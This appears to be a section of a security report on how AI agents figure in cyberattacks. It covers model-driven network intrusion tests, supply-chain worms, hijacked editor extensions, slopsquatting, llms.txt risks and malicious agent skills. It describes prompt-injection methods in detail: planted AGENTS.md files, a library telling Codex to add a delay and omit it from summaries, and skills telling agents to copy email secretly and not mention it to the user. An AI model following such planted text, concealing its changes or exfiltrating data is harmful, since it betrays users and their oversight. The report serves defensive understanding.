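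*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the institute spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the network in all 12 runs, with a median time of about 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished, but its medians were higher, at 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

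The two successful models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired tools when existing ones failed. A fixed script can't do this, and hiring a skilled human to do it would cost far more than $168 for 15 hours of work.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The absence of defenders may matter most, because an agent that explores a monitored network for 15 hours gives security staff many chances to notice it.

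Safeguards also make a considerable difference. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That would frustrate most attackers, but a persistent one may succeed by trying again.

An attacker can avoid a provider's refusals by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In tests during 2025, the AI Security Institute found these models six to ten months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the gap had narrowed when it tested again. The institute cautioned that these results do not predict whether open-weight models will match the latest jumps in ability. Even so, safeguards on the best models probably protect defenders only temporarily.

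The cost makes agents more attractive for some attacks than for others. For an extortion gang, $168 would be little to spend on taking over a company's network. An attacker who has slipped code onto thousands of ordinary laptops, most with little worth stealing, would do better to run a cheap script on all of them and use the agent only on the few that look promising.

### What can go wrong for the attacker

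An agent that relies on a hosted model stops working when the provider closes the account. Google disabled the assets associated with PROMPTSPY, for example, but the malware's developers had prepared for this by enabling their command server to send infected phones a new model key. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) notes that CLOSEDQUORUM can also continue if one of its providers drops out. Google Threat Intelligence Group also found services that sell attackers anonymous access to premium models, and automated systems that keep opening new accounts. Revoking a key will therefore stop a careless attacker but may only delay a professional one.

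Using the owner's account avoids this supply problem, but the owner may notice the bill. The provider can also see the requests, a weakness that a stolen password or a conventional remote-control program does not have.

Model traffic can also expose the agent on the network. An office computer that has never used AI and suddenly contacts four model providers is suspicious. On a developer's machine the same connections may look like normal work, so the value of this signal depends on what the organisation already uses. Malware with a built-in model also tends to contain written prompts and the addresses of AI services, and Talos's researchers use these traces to find samples. For now, the technology often makes attackers easier to notice. Google's November report concludes that agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity", although its analysts expect them to become stealthier.

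Agents also make mistakes that a tested script would not. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, it will complete a 20-step job without an error only about 36% of the time. It can notice an error and try again, but by then it may have crashed a program or triggered an alarm. Google's analysts have seen a large number of AI-written exploits that don't work, despite claims that they do.

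*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, shows uneven results. On tasks involving real software and hardware, the model succeeded 63% of the time at the easy level, 30% at the medium level and 39% at the hard level, and it solved none of the most difficult tasks. On longer scenarios that required it to plan and recover from setbacks, it averaged 59%. Those odds may satisfy an attacker who can try many targets, but they are much less attractive to someone who has one chance to get into a particular company unnoticed.

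Malware developers can reduce the errors by giving the model less freedom. CLOSEDQUORUM and x47.c both restrict it to actions that a programmer wrote beforehand, which limits the damage a poor choice can do to the operation. But the model then cannot invent a new approach when none of those actions fits, so the malware loses much of the adaptability that makes an agent useful to an attacker.

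## Which other software channels could deliver an unwanted agent?

An attacker could deliver an unwanted agent by hijacking a popular package, tampering with an editor extension or promoting a fake installer for an AI tool. Attackers used all three channels in 2025 and 2026, mostly to deliver programs that steal passwords and keys, and sometimes to open a backdoor for remote access. These campaigns show how far the channels reach, and after the Cline incident it is fairly safe to infer that they could also deliver an agent.

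### Packages from a deceived maintainer

A developer who installs a package trusts its maintainer and the maintainers of everything it depends on. Many organisations fetch the newest version automatically, so a bad release can spread before anyone examines it.

An attacker exploited this trust through axios, a JavaScript library that developers download more than 100 million times a week. In *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package*, an analysis for Google, Larsen, Lenz and colleagues (2026) report that the attacker added a malicious dependency to two axios releases on 31 March 2026. Anyone who installed either release also got the attacker's package. The attack lasted about three hours.

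AWS's *Amazon identifies North Korean hacker group behind open-source supply chain attacks* links the axios attack to three earlier ones, on the packages typo-crypto in March 2025 and debug and chalk that September. It attributes all four to a group often called Sapphire Sleet, based on evidence that includes reused code, similar install scripts and traces of the servers that controlled the malware. Amazon's investigators have medium confidence in the attribution, which the company announced on 29 July 2026, according to the news site MeriTalk.

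Google and Microsoft had already blamed North Korean hackers for the axios attack, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind major open-source supply chain attacks, Amazon says*, so that attribution is well supported. Linking the hackers to the other three attacks relies on Amazon's analysis.

The attackers got into debug, chalk and axios by deceiving a trusted maintainer. Amazon originally said this of all four attacks and corrected itself on 11 August. The typo-crypto attack reached few people, and Amazon's investigators think it was a rehearsal. The debug and chalk releases were far more damaging. The security company Wiz estimated that they affected about one in ten cloud environments within two hours.

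Amazon believes the group is motivated by money. The Record reports that the group's attacks are meant to steal passwords, cryptocurrency and personal data, and that North Korea stole more than $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025.

### Worms that publish their own packages

Shai-Hulud is a family of malware that spreads from package to package on its own. Trent (2026) describes the cycle in *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine*. A developer installs an infected package, and its install script searches the machine for credentials. If the script finds a publishing token, it releases infected versions of every package the token covers. Other developers install those, and the cycle repeats. Most victims notice nothing because the installation finishes normally.

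The first wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm compromised about 180 packages in September 2025, according to Hackread's *Shai Hulud npm Worm Impacts 26,000+ Repos in Supply Chain Attack* (2025). The news site CyberScoop reported that a second wave in November reached almost 500 packages and exposed more than 26,000 GitHub repositories in less than a day.

On 11 May 2026 attackers started a wave without stealing a token. They took over the release process of TanStack, a group of JavaScript packages, by poisoning its build cache, according to the internet security company Akamai. Cline's release job had the same weakness, but TanStack's build job used trusted publishing, so the attackers could publish with the job's own short-lived credential. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, identified the resulting packages as the first malicious npm packages with valid provenance.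 The attestations were accurate about where the packages came from, but the attackers controlled the build job.

The worm's source code appeared on GitHub the next day. Unit 42 attributes the May waves to a criminal group called TeamPCP but warns that any competent attacker can now repeat them. In one hour on 19 May, attackers published 639 infected versions of 323 packages, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. The infected versions delivered programs that steal credentials.

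A variant called ChainDrop followed in August. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) gave an early count. The higher figure in TechRadar's headline, *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, seems to count versions rather than packages. Aikido, whose researchers supplied the data, found at least 868 affected packages in 1,381 versions.

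None of these figures is a number of victims. The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly total. Most would have been of clean versions, and some, as with the Cline downloads, were automated fetches.

The waves have continued, varying in size. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found an older version of the worm in only four npm releases. In October another variant compromised one release of the tensorlake package, which was later removed from the registry. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that this variant left a background service that would delete the user's home folder if someone revoked the victim's stolen GitHub token. Security staff normally revoke stolen credentials first and clean up afterwards, but here they had to disable the service before revoking the token.

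The tensorlake variant also searched for the settings of Anthropic's Claude and keys to cloud services. The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026) lists AI tool settings among the places the worm now searches. A stolen AI key could give a smuggled agent the model access it needs.

Another variant, Miasma, used coding agents without delivering one. According to SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code*, it planted the same loader in seven kinds of settings file, including those of Claude Code, Gemini and Cursor. These files can start commands when a developer opens a project folder or installs its dependencies, so just opening a familiar-looking project could infect the developer's machine.

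In November 2026 attackers hijacked Microsoft's official Agent Framework, a package for building AI agents, on PyPI (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*). They published two malicious releases within 33 minutes. The releases carried an ordinary credential stealer, which ran every time the user started Python and looked for secrets from Microsoft's Azure cloud and GitHub's build service, according to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*.

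### Editor extensions

Programmers install extensions for their editors from a marketplace. They trust the publisher's name and often let the editor install new versions automatically. An extension generally has the same permissions as the editor, which usually include access to private source code.

In July 2025 an attacker used the extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant, to send instructions to an agent that people already had. The extension's build system held a GitHub token with more access than it needed. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used this token to add code to the extension's public repository. The automated release process then included the code in version 1.84.0.

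The code was designed to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*. The planted prompt contained instructions to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025). As with any hijacked agent, the attacker only had to supply the instructions.

No safeguard caught the change before release. A syntax error prevented the code from working, although the model might have refused such a destructive request even if it had run. Amazon replaced the credentials, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean 1.85.0. It did not publish how many people had installed the bad version.

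Amazon first described only an attempted change that had not affected users, according to a copy of its notice in thenote.app's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025). In an update dated two days later, Amazon acknowledged that it had distributed the code. Users who read only the first notice may not have realised that the attacker's code was on their computers.

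In a later, more serious case on 29 October 2026, the Cursor code editor's marketplace supplied a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, at most 5,000 users were affected. The copy had the genuine extension's identifier, so users had no obvious reason to doubt it. Cursor updates extensions automatically by default, according to a security executive cited in *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026).

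The same executive said the attacker had published through Anthropic's official account on the marketplace. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published two weeks after the attack, gives a different explanation. It traces the intrusion to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks AI, a company that ran models for it, and that Fireworks had exposed.

Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, reports that the key Cursor had entrusted to a supplier could only read a shared data store, but Cursor had left further credentials in the store's records. The attacker used these to reach Cursor's internal services and place the altered extension directly on the cache that supplied the marketplace. Stricter checks on who could publish as Anthropic would not have helped, because the attacker bypassed publishing.

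The extension delivered a remote-access backdoor, not an agent. The backdoor was meant to let the attacker log in to the computer through a connection that restarted whenever it dropped. This failed on most machines because the code contained errors and the extension lacked administrator rights. The extension could still send the attacker details such as the computer's name and the user's email address, and leave scripts that kept running after the user removed the extension.

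Cursor got the attacker's server taken offline, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. It also stopped sending model traffic to Fireworks. Affected users had to remove the leftover scripts and login key separately and replace any credentials the attacker might have reached.

### False installers

Some attackers persuade people to install the malware themselves. New AI tools are useful bait because many people want to try them before they know what the official website looks like. OpenClaw was especially easy to imitate, since it had several names within a few months.

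On 2 March 2026 the security company Intel 471 found a copy of OpenClaw's website that delivered a program that steals information. The site used a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page persuades visitors to copy a command and run it on their computer. Developers may not find this strange, because many genuine tools install the same way.

Other attackers used OpenClaw's name in the places where developers normally look for software. The security company SecureLayer7 analysed a malicious VS Code extension called ClawdBot Agent, after one of OpenClaw's earlier names. In May someone published a PyPI package called openclaw-agent. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-4183* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, its author meant it to create a backdoor and steal sensitive data, but the code the analyst examined did not send out the contents of sensitive files.

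Attackers have also put lures on the real website of Anthropic, the AI company behind Claude, where users can share links to conversations and to small web pages called artifacts. A visitor may trust the address without realising that a stranger wrote the content. In June 2026, attackers used shared chats to make ClickFix instructions look credible to software developers (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts warn Claude feature hijacked by hackers to launch major malware campaign*). A month later, attackers used an artifact as bait in a campaign involving SectopRat, a program that gives them remote control of a computer (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Hackers hid dangerous malware on a page hidden in Anthopic's Claude.ai domain*).

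The number of victims is unclear. Such campaigns rarely have a clear end, because attackers can soon put up another site or shared page after a hosting company or chatbot provider removes the first.

### Has anyone else delivered a whole agent?

The hijacked Cline release appears to be the only publicly documented case of a compromised software release installing a complete AI agent. The Carbonato botnet also installs one, but it gets in through exposed server controls rather than a package, an extension or a fake installer.

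Despite its title, *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports on malicious skills, which work through an agent the user already has. TweakTown's *OpenClaw trojan uses AI agents to take control of 28,000 systems* describes something closer to the Cline case. But it relies on another outlet's report, and the figure of 28,000 may be a misreported count of OpenClaw installations that their owners had left exposed to the internet.

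An attacker could change what these channels deliver without much difficulty. AWS describes packages that look harmless in the registry but fetch files from a server the attacker controls. By changing those files, the attacker can make every installed copy malicious at once, without publishing a new version. The new files could contain an agent as easily as a password stealer.

The main obstacle to planting an agent is probably that simple theft pays sooner. Worms now collect keys for AI services, and a planted agent could use them to access a model, but an attacker can also use them to run agents on a separate server.

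## How can a coding agent be led to install software its user never chose?

In the attacks on axios and Cline, a person or an automated build asked for a package and received a compromised version. But a coding agent often decides which package to ask for. Someone who tells an agent to add a login page to a website probably hasn't said which packages to use, and may not care. The agent looks through the project's files, finds the documentation for a suitable login service and runs the installation command given there. If the program stops with an error about a missing component, the agent installs the component and tries again.

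A coding agent needs to be able to install packages to be useful for most programming work. Project files, documentation and error messages can each determine what it installs, and the user may not have read any of them.

The installation command usually identifies a package only by name. On npm and PyPI, an unused name generally goes to the first person who registers it. According to *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), a study of package names that models make up, anyone with an email address can register such a name, and neither registry reviews a first upload. Whoever holds the name can then run code on the computer of anyone who installs the package.

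An agent can pick up a dangerous software name because an attacker planted it, because legitimate documentation mentions a name that nobody owns, or because the model invented it.

### Planted instructions

On 22 October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding a planted AGENTS.md file in a customer's Downloads folder (David, 2026, *AGENTS.md in Downloads*). Projects commonly use a file with this name to give coding agents standing instructions, and an agent that starts work in a folder containing one may load and follow it. The planted file contained an instruction to install an npm package already known to be malicious.

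Forever Security says it stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran. It could not work out how the file reached the folder, so nobody knows whether an attacker targeted this customer specifically. In the company's own tests, similar files hijacked both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The folder matters because browsers normally save files from the web there, and few people would expect a text file among their downloads to contain instructions that an agent would follow.

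A malicious package can also write the file itself. In a demonstration by the chip company NVIDIA, a library checked whether Codex was running it and, if so, created an AGENTS.md file with instructions to add a five-minute delay to programs that Codex wrote and leave the delay out of its summaries. The attacker gained no new access, because the library was already running code on the machine, but could get the harmful change into the developer's own source code, among edits the developer had asked for.

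Attackers don't need a special file either. A developer who asks an agent to fix a reported bug exposes it to the same kind of text that Cline's bot read unattended. The agent may also read the report's comments and any linked PDFs and websites. *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Concordia University turned six bug reports from two open-source projects into 696 hostile variants. Vaughan reports that 79% of the attacks succeeded. Six original reports cover only a narrow range of programming work, but that rate is too high to be explained by a few lucky phrasings.

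Asking an agent to inspect a library before using it can also let an attacker in. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how text planted in a library's files led agents to run the attacker's code when they were asked to search the library for security weaknesses. The demonstration covered Claude Code with three Anthropic models, including Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

Settings files like the ones the Miasma worm planted can start an attack without prompt injection. Google examined one, apparently part of a coding challenge, that was designed to download and run code from the web when someone opened the project. Antivirus engines missed it for several days. A Google analyst confirmed it was malicious, and the company linked it to an attacker it was already tracking.

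### Honest documentation with unclaimed names

Many companies now publish documentation for AI models in a file called llms.txt. This short plain-text guide saves an agent from searching the whole website, and it often includes installation commands. The programmer Jeremy Howard proposed the convention in September 2024, according to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive*. *Three times as many provider sites serve llms.txt as security.txt* (2026) reports that 7,588 of 26,886 API providers' websites, about 28%, had the file in November.

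In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at an Israeli start-up published a study of the packages and web domains that these files point to. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that they searched 6,214 active domains, including some owned by big technology firms, defence contractors and members of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies. On 120 sites, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered.

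TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists possible reasons, including typos, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a model had partly made up. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* adds that some of the packages did not exist yet, and identifies the start-up as Pandex. The unclaimed web domains matter because some instructions involve downloading a script from a web address and running it, so anyone who buys an expired domain can supply a different script.

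The researchers registered a handful of the names and uploaded harmless packages that contacted their server when installed. The server received a few dozen responses from large companies and start-ups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation, and the records showed that Claude, Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were involved.

Accounts of the study disagree on some figures. Schneier gives 8,265 files and Tom's Hardware gives 8,565. The one-digit difference looks like a copying error, and about 1.4% of the files had the problem either way. *Your supplier's docs now tell your AI what to install* (Heaton, 2026) counts 227 installation commands, while Tom's Hardware counts 237 references. These may be different measures, since the larger figure seems to include web domains.

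Schneier reports a response from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, and Tom's Hardware reports one after four minutes. *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク* (三村, 2026), an article for a Japanese security news site, reports that both happened, with the first response coming within four minutes and another Fortune 500 company following within the hour.

The experiment shows that agents install such packages in real companies, but gives little idea of how often. The accounts do not separate installations by agents from any that people started themselves, or show how many of the installations an employee had approved. The researchers withheld the companies' names while repairs were under way, so outsiders cannot check who was affected.

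A controlled test reported by 三村 makes the result more convincing. The researchers tried five configurations of leading models with two command-line agents. In some runs, the user's task named only the vendor, not the package. The agent found the official documentation by itself and installed the unregistered package.

They also found that someone had already exploited the weakness. Clerk, which provides login services, had documentation for agents that gave a command's short name without naming its package. If the command isn't installed, npm's command runner can look for a package with the same name in the public registry. A stranger had registered a package under that name, and its code sent information about the computer to an outside server. Clerk has since changed its documentation to specify the genuine package.

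In a passage that a reader quoted below Schneier's post, Hertz contrasts this with prompt injection. The attacker doesn't have to plant an instruction, because one written by a real company can be harmless at first and become dangerous only after someone else claims the name it mentions. A filter that looks for hostile wording would therefore miss it.

Attackers can plant instructions in llms.txt files too. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, found prompt injections in a few of the 584,107 files it examined. A company might not notice an injection in its own file for some time. *The file nobody watches* (webhosting.today, 2026) audited 736 hosting and infrastructure companies and found that 110 had an llms.txt file. It found no control at any of them that would detect a change to the file.

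### Package names that models invent

A language model asked for code may recommend a package that does not exist, because the name resembles real ones. Registering such a name in the hope that someone will install it is called slopsquatting. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026).

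Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes an early experiment in which Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and noted the package names they invented. One was a plausible but wrong name for the command-line tools of the AI company Hugging Face. In January 2024 Lanyado published a harmless package under that name, and it had 30,000 downloads in three months. As with Cline, many of the downloads may have been automated.

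Joseph Spracklen and colleagues made the first large measurement of how often models recommend packages that do not exist, using 16 models from 2023 and 2024 to generate 576,000 code samples. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), 19.7% of the recommended packages did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with the same questions and five newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 answers, the models made up between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of all answers contained at least one made-up name.

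The best of the newer models did no better than the best model in the earlier study. The large gap between commercial and open models had disappeared, but Churilov tested only one open model, a leading one. Small models that people run on their own hardware may still invent names much more often.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registers one could reach customers of several AI companies. Earlier versions of the paper gave 127. Churilov lowered the figure in November after checking the live registries and finding that many of the supposedly invented names came from correct code, where a package's name differs from the name programmers use to load it.

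Churilov measured how often models made up package names when answering questions, not how often agents installed them. An agent that searches the web or checks the registry may correct its mistake before running a command. If it tries to install a name that nobody has registered, the package manager returns an error and installs nothing. But an agent makes many more decisions than a person copying code from a chatbot, so even a low error rate gives an attacker plenty of chances.

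Of 2,282 invented package names that did not exist when the models produced them, only 25 had been registered about six months later. One of these packages contained malware, one was an empty placeholder, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. If the models produce the registered names about as often as the other invented names, roughly three answers in 10,000 would include a name registered after the test. Many of those packages may be harmless, since researchers and defenders also register names.

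Churilov had accidentally left the list of names common to all the models on a public website for six months, which made it possible to check whether publication attracts squatters. Published names were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones, but the test was too small to detect anything except a large effect, and few people seem to have seen the list. The result is mild evidence that attackers aren't yet rushing to register these names, although compiling a list would not be expensive. Churilov estimates the model fees for a comparable survey at about $1,160.

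Models can also invent web addresses. In an attack Unit 42 calls phantom squatting, an attacker registers a plausible address that a model has made up for a company's portal or programming interface. An agent that downloads software from that address may get the attacker's code, just as it may when it installs an invented package.

### Why it isn't enough to check that a package exists

Checking that a package name exists in the registry doesn't protect against an attacker who has already registered it. The check catches only missing names, a harmless mistake that the package manager would have caught anyway. Every package in Hertz's experiment would have passed the check, because the researchers had made sure that it existed.

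The same difficulty affects the measurements. Churilov counts a name as invented only if no package had it when the model gave its answer. A name that an attacker had already claimed would count as real, so the study leaves out some of the cases that matter most. It did find at least 23 names that models still suggested after the registries had removed malware published under those names.

Spracklen and three other researchers have since trained models to avoid inventing package names, using the registry to judge which names are valid. According to Churilov, they acknowledge that an attacker can corrupt this training by registering an invented name first, so that the model learns to treat it as genuine. *PackMonitor* aims to prevent a model from ever giving a nonexistent name, but such a method would still need some way to exclude malicious packages that exist.

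A better check covers who published the package, how long it has existed, how many people use it, and whether it matches the product the user wanted. Checking age alone would have stopped the first installation in the llms.txt study, which happened four minutes after the package appeared. The experimental system in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) similarly examines information about a package before accepting code from a local model. If a name looks invented, the system requests another answer and eventually passes the task to a different model.

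In *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, Rubino tested ten models on 30 package names already known to be invented. The models accepted between 0% and 87% of the names, and a small local coding model did worst. With a tool that checks packages, the range fell to between 0% and 3%. Rubino makes the tool, and such names are probably the easiest for it to catch. It may do less well against a malicious package uploaded an hour earlier.

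None of these checks can guarantee safety. The axios releases came from a popular, well-established package that a careful agent would have had good reason to choose.

### Who is responsible?

Companies that publish documentation have the simplest fix. They know which package they meant, so they can correct the name or register it themselves before a stranger does. TechRadar concludes that they need to clean up their files, as Clerk did. But correcting a vendor's website doesn't protect against a name planted in someone's Downloads folder or invented by a model.

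Hertz puts more of the blame on the way agents work. "The trust model is broken," he told an interviewer, because both agents and the people supervising them accept vendors' documentation without question. Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research did not respond to requests for comment on the study before it was published.

Makers of coding agents could reasonably reply that an agent has to trust some documentation to do its job, and that the user decides where it works and what it may run. They have taken a similar position before. *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* (Antunovic) describes how researchers reported in February 2026 that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI kept trusting a project folder in later sessions once a user had approved it, even though its contents could change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google closed the report without making a change.

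Antunovic, writing for a blog that promotes a security product, accepts that the tools were working as designed. But the design still leaves a lot to the user, who approved the folder as it was that day and could not have judged a file added a month later.

David advises users to keep agents out of Downloads and other folders they don't control, and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run. This is sensible for a planted file, but it would not have helped someone whose agent read Clerk's official documentation. A prompt asking that user to approve the command would have shown a name that looked right.

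Registries can prevent some of these attacks by reserving names. Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team and the security company Socket. PyPI's existing rules blocked some of the names but left 41 available, and Socket judged that an outsider could register 12 of the 18 names on npm. But a registry cannot reserve every name a model might invent, or know which unclaimed names appear in thousands of companies' documentation.

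The agent's maker is in the best position to reduce all three risks, because the harness handles the installation command wherever the package name came from. The harness could hold back a package that is minutes old, or one whose publisher has no visible connection to the vendor, and tell the user why, though this would sometimes delay a legitimate installation. Documentation owners should still correct their files, which takes little effort and also protects people who copy the commands by hand.

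## How can an agent its owner chose come to serve an attacker?

If an agent is already running on a computer, an attacker only has to get instructions to it. The attacker can persuade the owner to install a malicious add-on, or plant text in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared document.

### What an add-on gains from the agent

A coding agent loads a skill in stages. At the start of a session, it reads a short description of each installed skill. When the user's request matches a description, the agent reads the full instructions and runs any scripts they call for. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detection tools, notes that each stage gives an attacker a different opening.

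A skill's scripts run with the user's permissions. The agent gives the skill's written instructions roughly the same authority as a request from its owner, according to The Hacker News' *Fake AI Agent Skill Passed Security* (2026). Unit 42 regards installing a skill as handing over control of the agent's identity, because a malicious skill can act through the accounts the agent is logged in to. A malicious skill usually starts with access to everything its user can reach, whereas malware on a phone often has to break out of a restricted space before it can do much.

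*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways of using that access. An email skill used only written instructions to make the agent copy messages to an outside address without telling its owner. A skill for the messaging service Slack barred the agent from asking its owner questions. A third skill sent all of the agent's requests to Claude through the attacker's server, where the attacker could read every prompt and substitute a different model.

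Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills and classed 110 of them as data thieves, which fetched and ran outside code, mostly to steal credentials. They classed only 16 as agent hijackers, which tried to override the agent's instructions. One skill copied a genuine tool for making presentations and added three lines that led the agent to upload the user's files.

A tool server may run on the owner's machine, with the owner's permissions, or on someone else's. A remote server cannot open the owner's files directly, but the agent sends it data and reads what it returns, so a malicious one can still collect information and try to steer the agent. An attacker can also combine a skill with a tool server. Liu and colleagues found a skill that included a preconfigured tool server connection to the attacker's workspace. An agent that saved work there would have given it to the attacker.

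### How a skill can change after review

Many skills send the agent to a web page or download that the publisher can change after the skill has been reviewed, without changing the skill itself.

The security company AIR tested this with a skill called brand-landingpage, presented as a way to build web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR submitted it to a repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. The stars came from other people's skills, but they made AIR's skill look trustworthy too. *26 000 ИИ-агентов скачали «полезный инструмент»* (Antipov, 2026), an article for a Russian security news site, reports that AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, designers and salespeople.

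The skill's files were harmless. They sent the agent for setup instructions to a website that AIR owned, which at first led to Google's genuine documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA passed the skill because they checked its files without opening the link. After people had installed it, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only collected the user's email address, but a criminal could have used the same method to steal files.

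AIR estimates that about 26,000 agents installed the skill, some of them in corporate accounts. Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed this figure and that AIR sells a managed marketplace for skills, so it has an interest in alarming people. The weakness is real even if the figure is too high. An organisation that allowed only the exact version it had reviewed would still have been exposed, because the skill never changed.

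A criminal used a simpler approach in July 2026. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces a family of skills that imitated those of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July someone copied Paperclip's source code into a GitHub organisation with a similar name. The copied skills appeared on the registry skills.sh on 5 July and still contained nothing malicious. On 11 July, after installations had begun, the attacker added a setup guide that led agents to download a credential stealer. The stealer searched more than 100 places, including the settings of AI coding tools, for passwords and keys.

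The main skill files still described ordinary tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip was missing, so someone who read only the main file would have found nothing alarming. Some skills also led the agent to the guide indirectly, by referring it to other skills.

The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI that month. Defenders identified one in under two hours and the other in under one. The skills, by contrast, remained available for about three weeks after they turned malicious, and appeared on the skills.sh list of trending skills in that time. The delay was mostly in detection, since Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

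Some legitimate skills also update themselves. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report for Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026), describes one from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The skill regularly checked Moltbook's website for a new version and replaced its own instructions. Anyone who controlled the website, whether Moltbook's operator or an intruder, could therefore have given orders to every agent that used the skill.

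Unit 42 found a publisher who did exploit such an arrangement. A skill called money-radar offered advice on banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. Whenever the owner asked a question, the agent fetched a list of products from the publisher's website and recommended them through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations at any time. The agent was working for the publisher, though the owner lost no passwords and may never have noticed anything wrong.

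### How common are malicious skills?

Estimates range from under 0.2% to about 17% of skills, mainly because researchers searched different places and used different standards of proof.

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026 from two registries that list skills found on public GitHub pages. Automated checks flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran these in isolated containers baited with fake credentials, then manually examined the 762 that did something questionable. They counted a skill as malicious only if two reviewers independently agreed that it was. They confirmed 157 malicious skills, or 0.16% of the total, and the registries later removed all of them.

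The count of 157 is a minimum, because each test run lasted at most 60 seconds and an attacker can delay malicious behavior for longer than that. The researchers examined a sample of 413 suspicious skills that had not misbehaved in testing and found that 93.2% contained a dormant trigger, which would act only under conditions the test had not met. A dormant trigger does not prove bad intent, so the true total could be slightly above 157 or many times higher.

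The security company Koi examined all 2,857 skills on one marketplace, ClawHub, and reported in *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious Clawedbot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) that 341 were malicious and 335 of those seemed to belong to a single campaign. Most posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and asked the user to first install another program, which stole passwords and other data. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills, but the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from 12% to under 8%.

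Beurer-Kellner and colleagues studied the same marketplace at almost the same time and found only 76 malicious skills out of 3,984. They confirmed each malicious skill by hand and did not have time to review everything their scanners had flagged, so they also call their count incomplete.

Guo and colleagues gathered a larger collection of 703 malicious skills from ClawHub. They started with skills that security companies had already reported, looked for others from the same accounts or on similar topics, and recovered deleted ones from old copies. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% relied on a false prerequisite like the ones Koi found.

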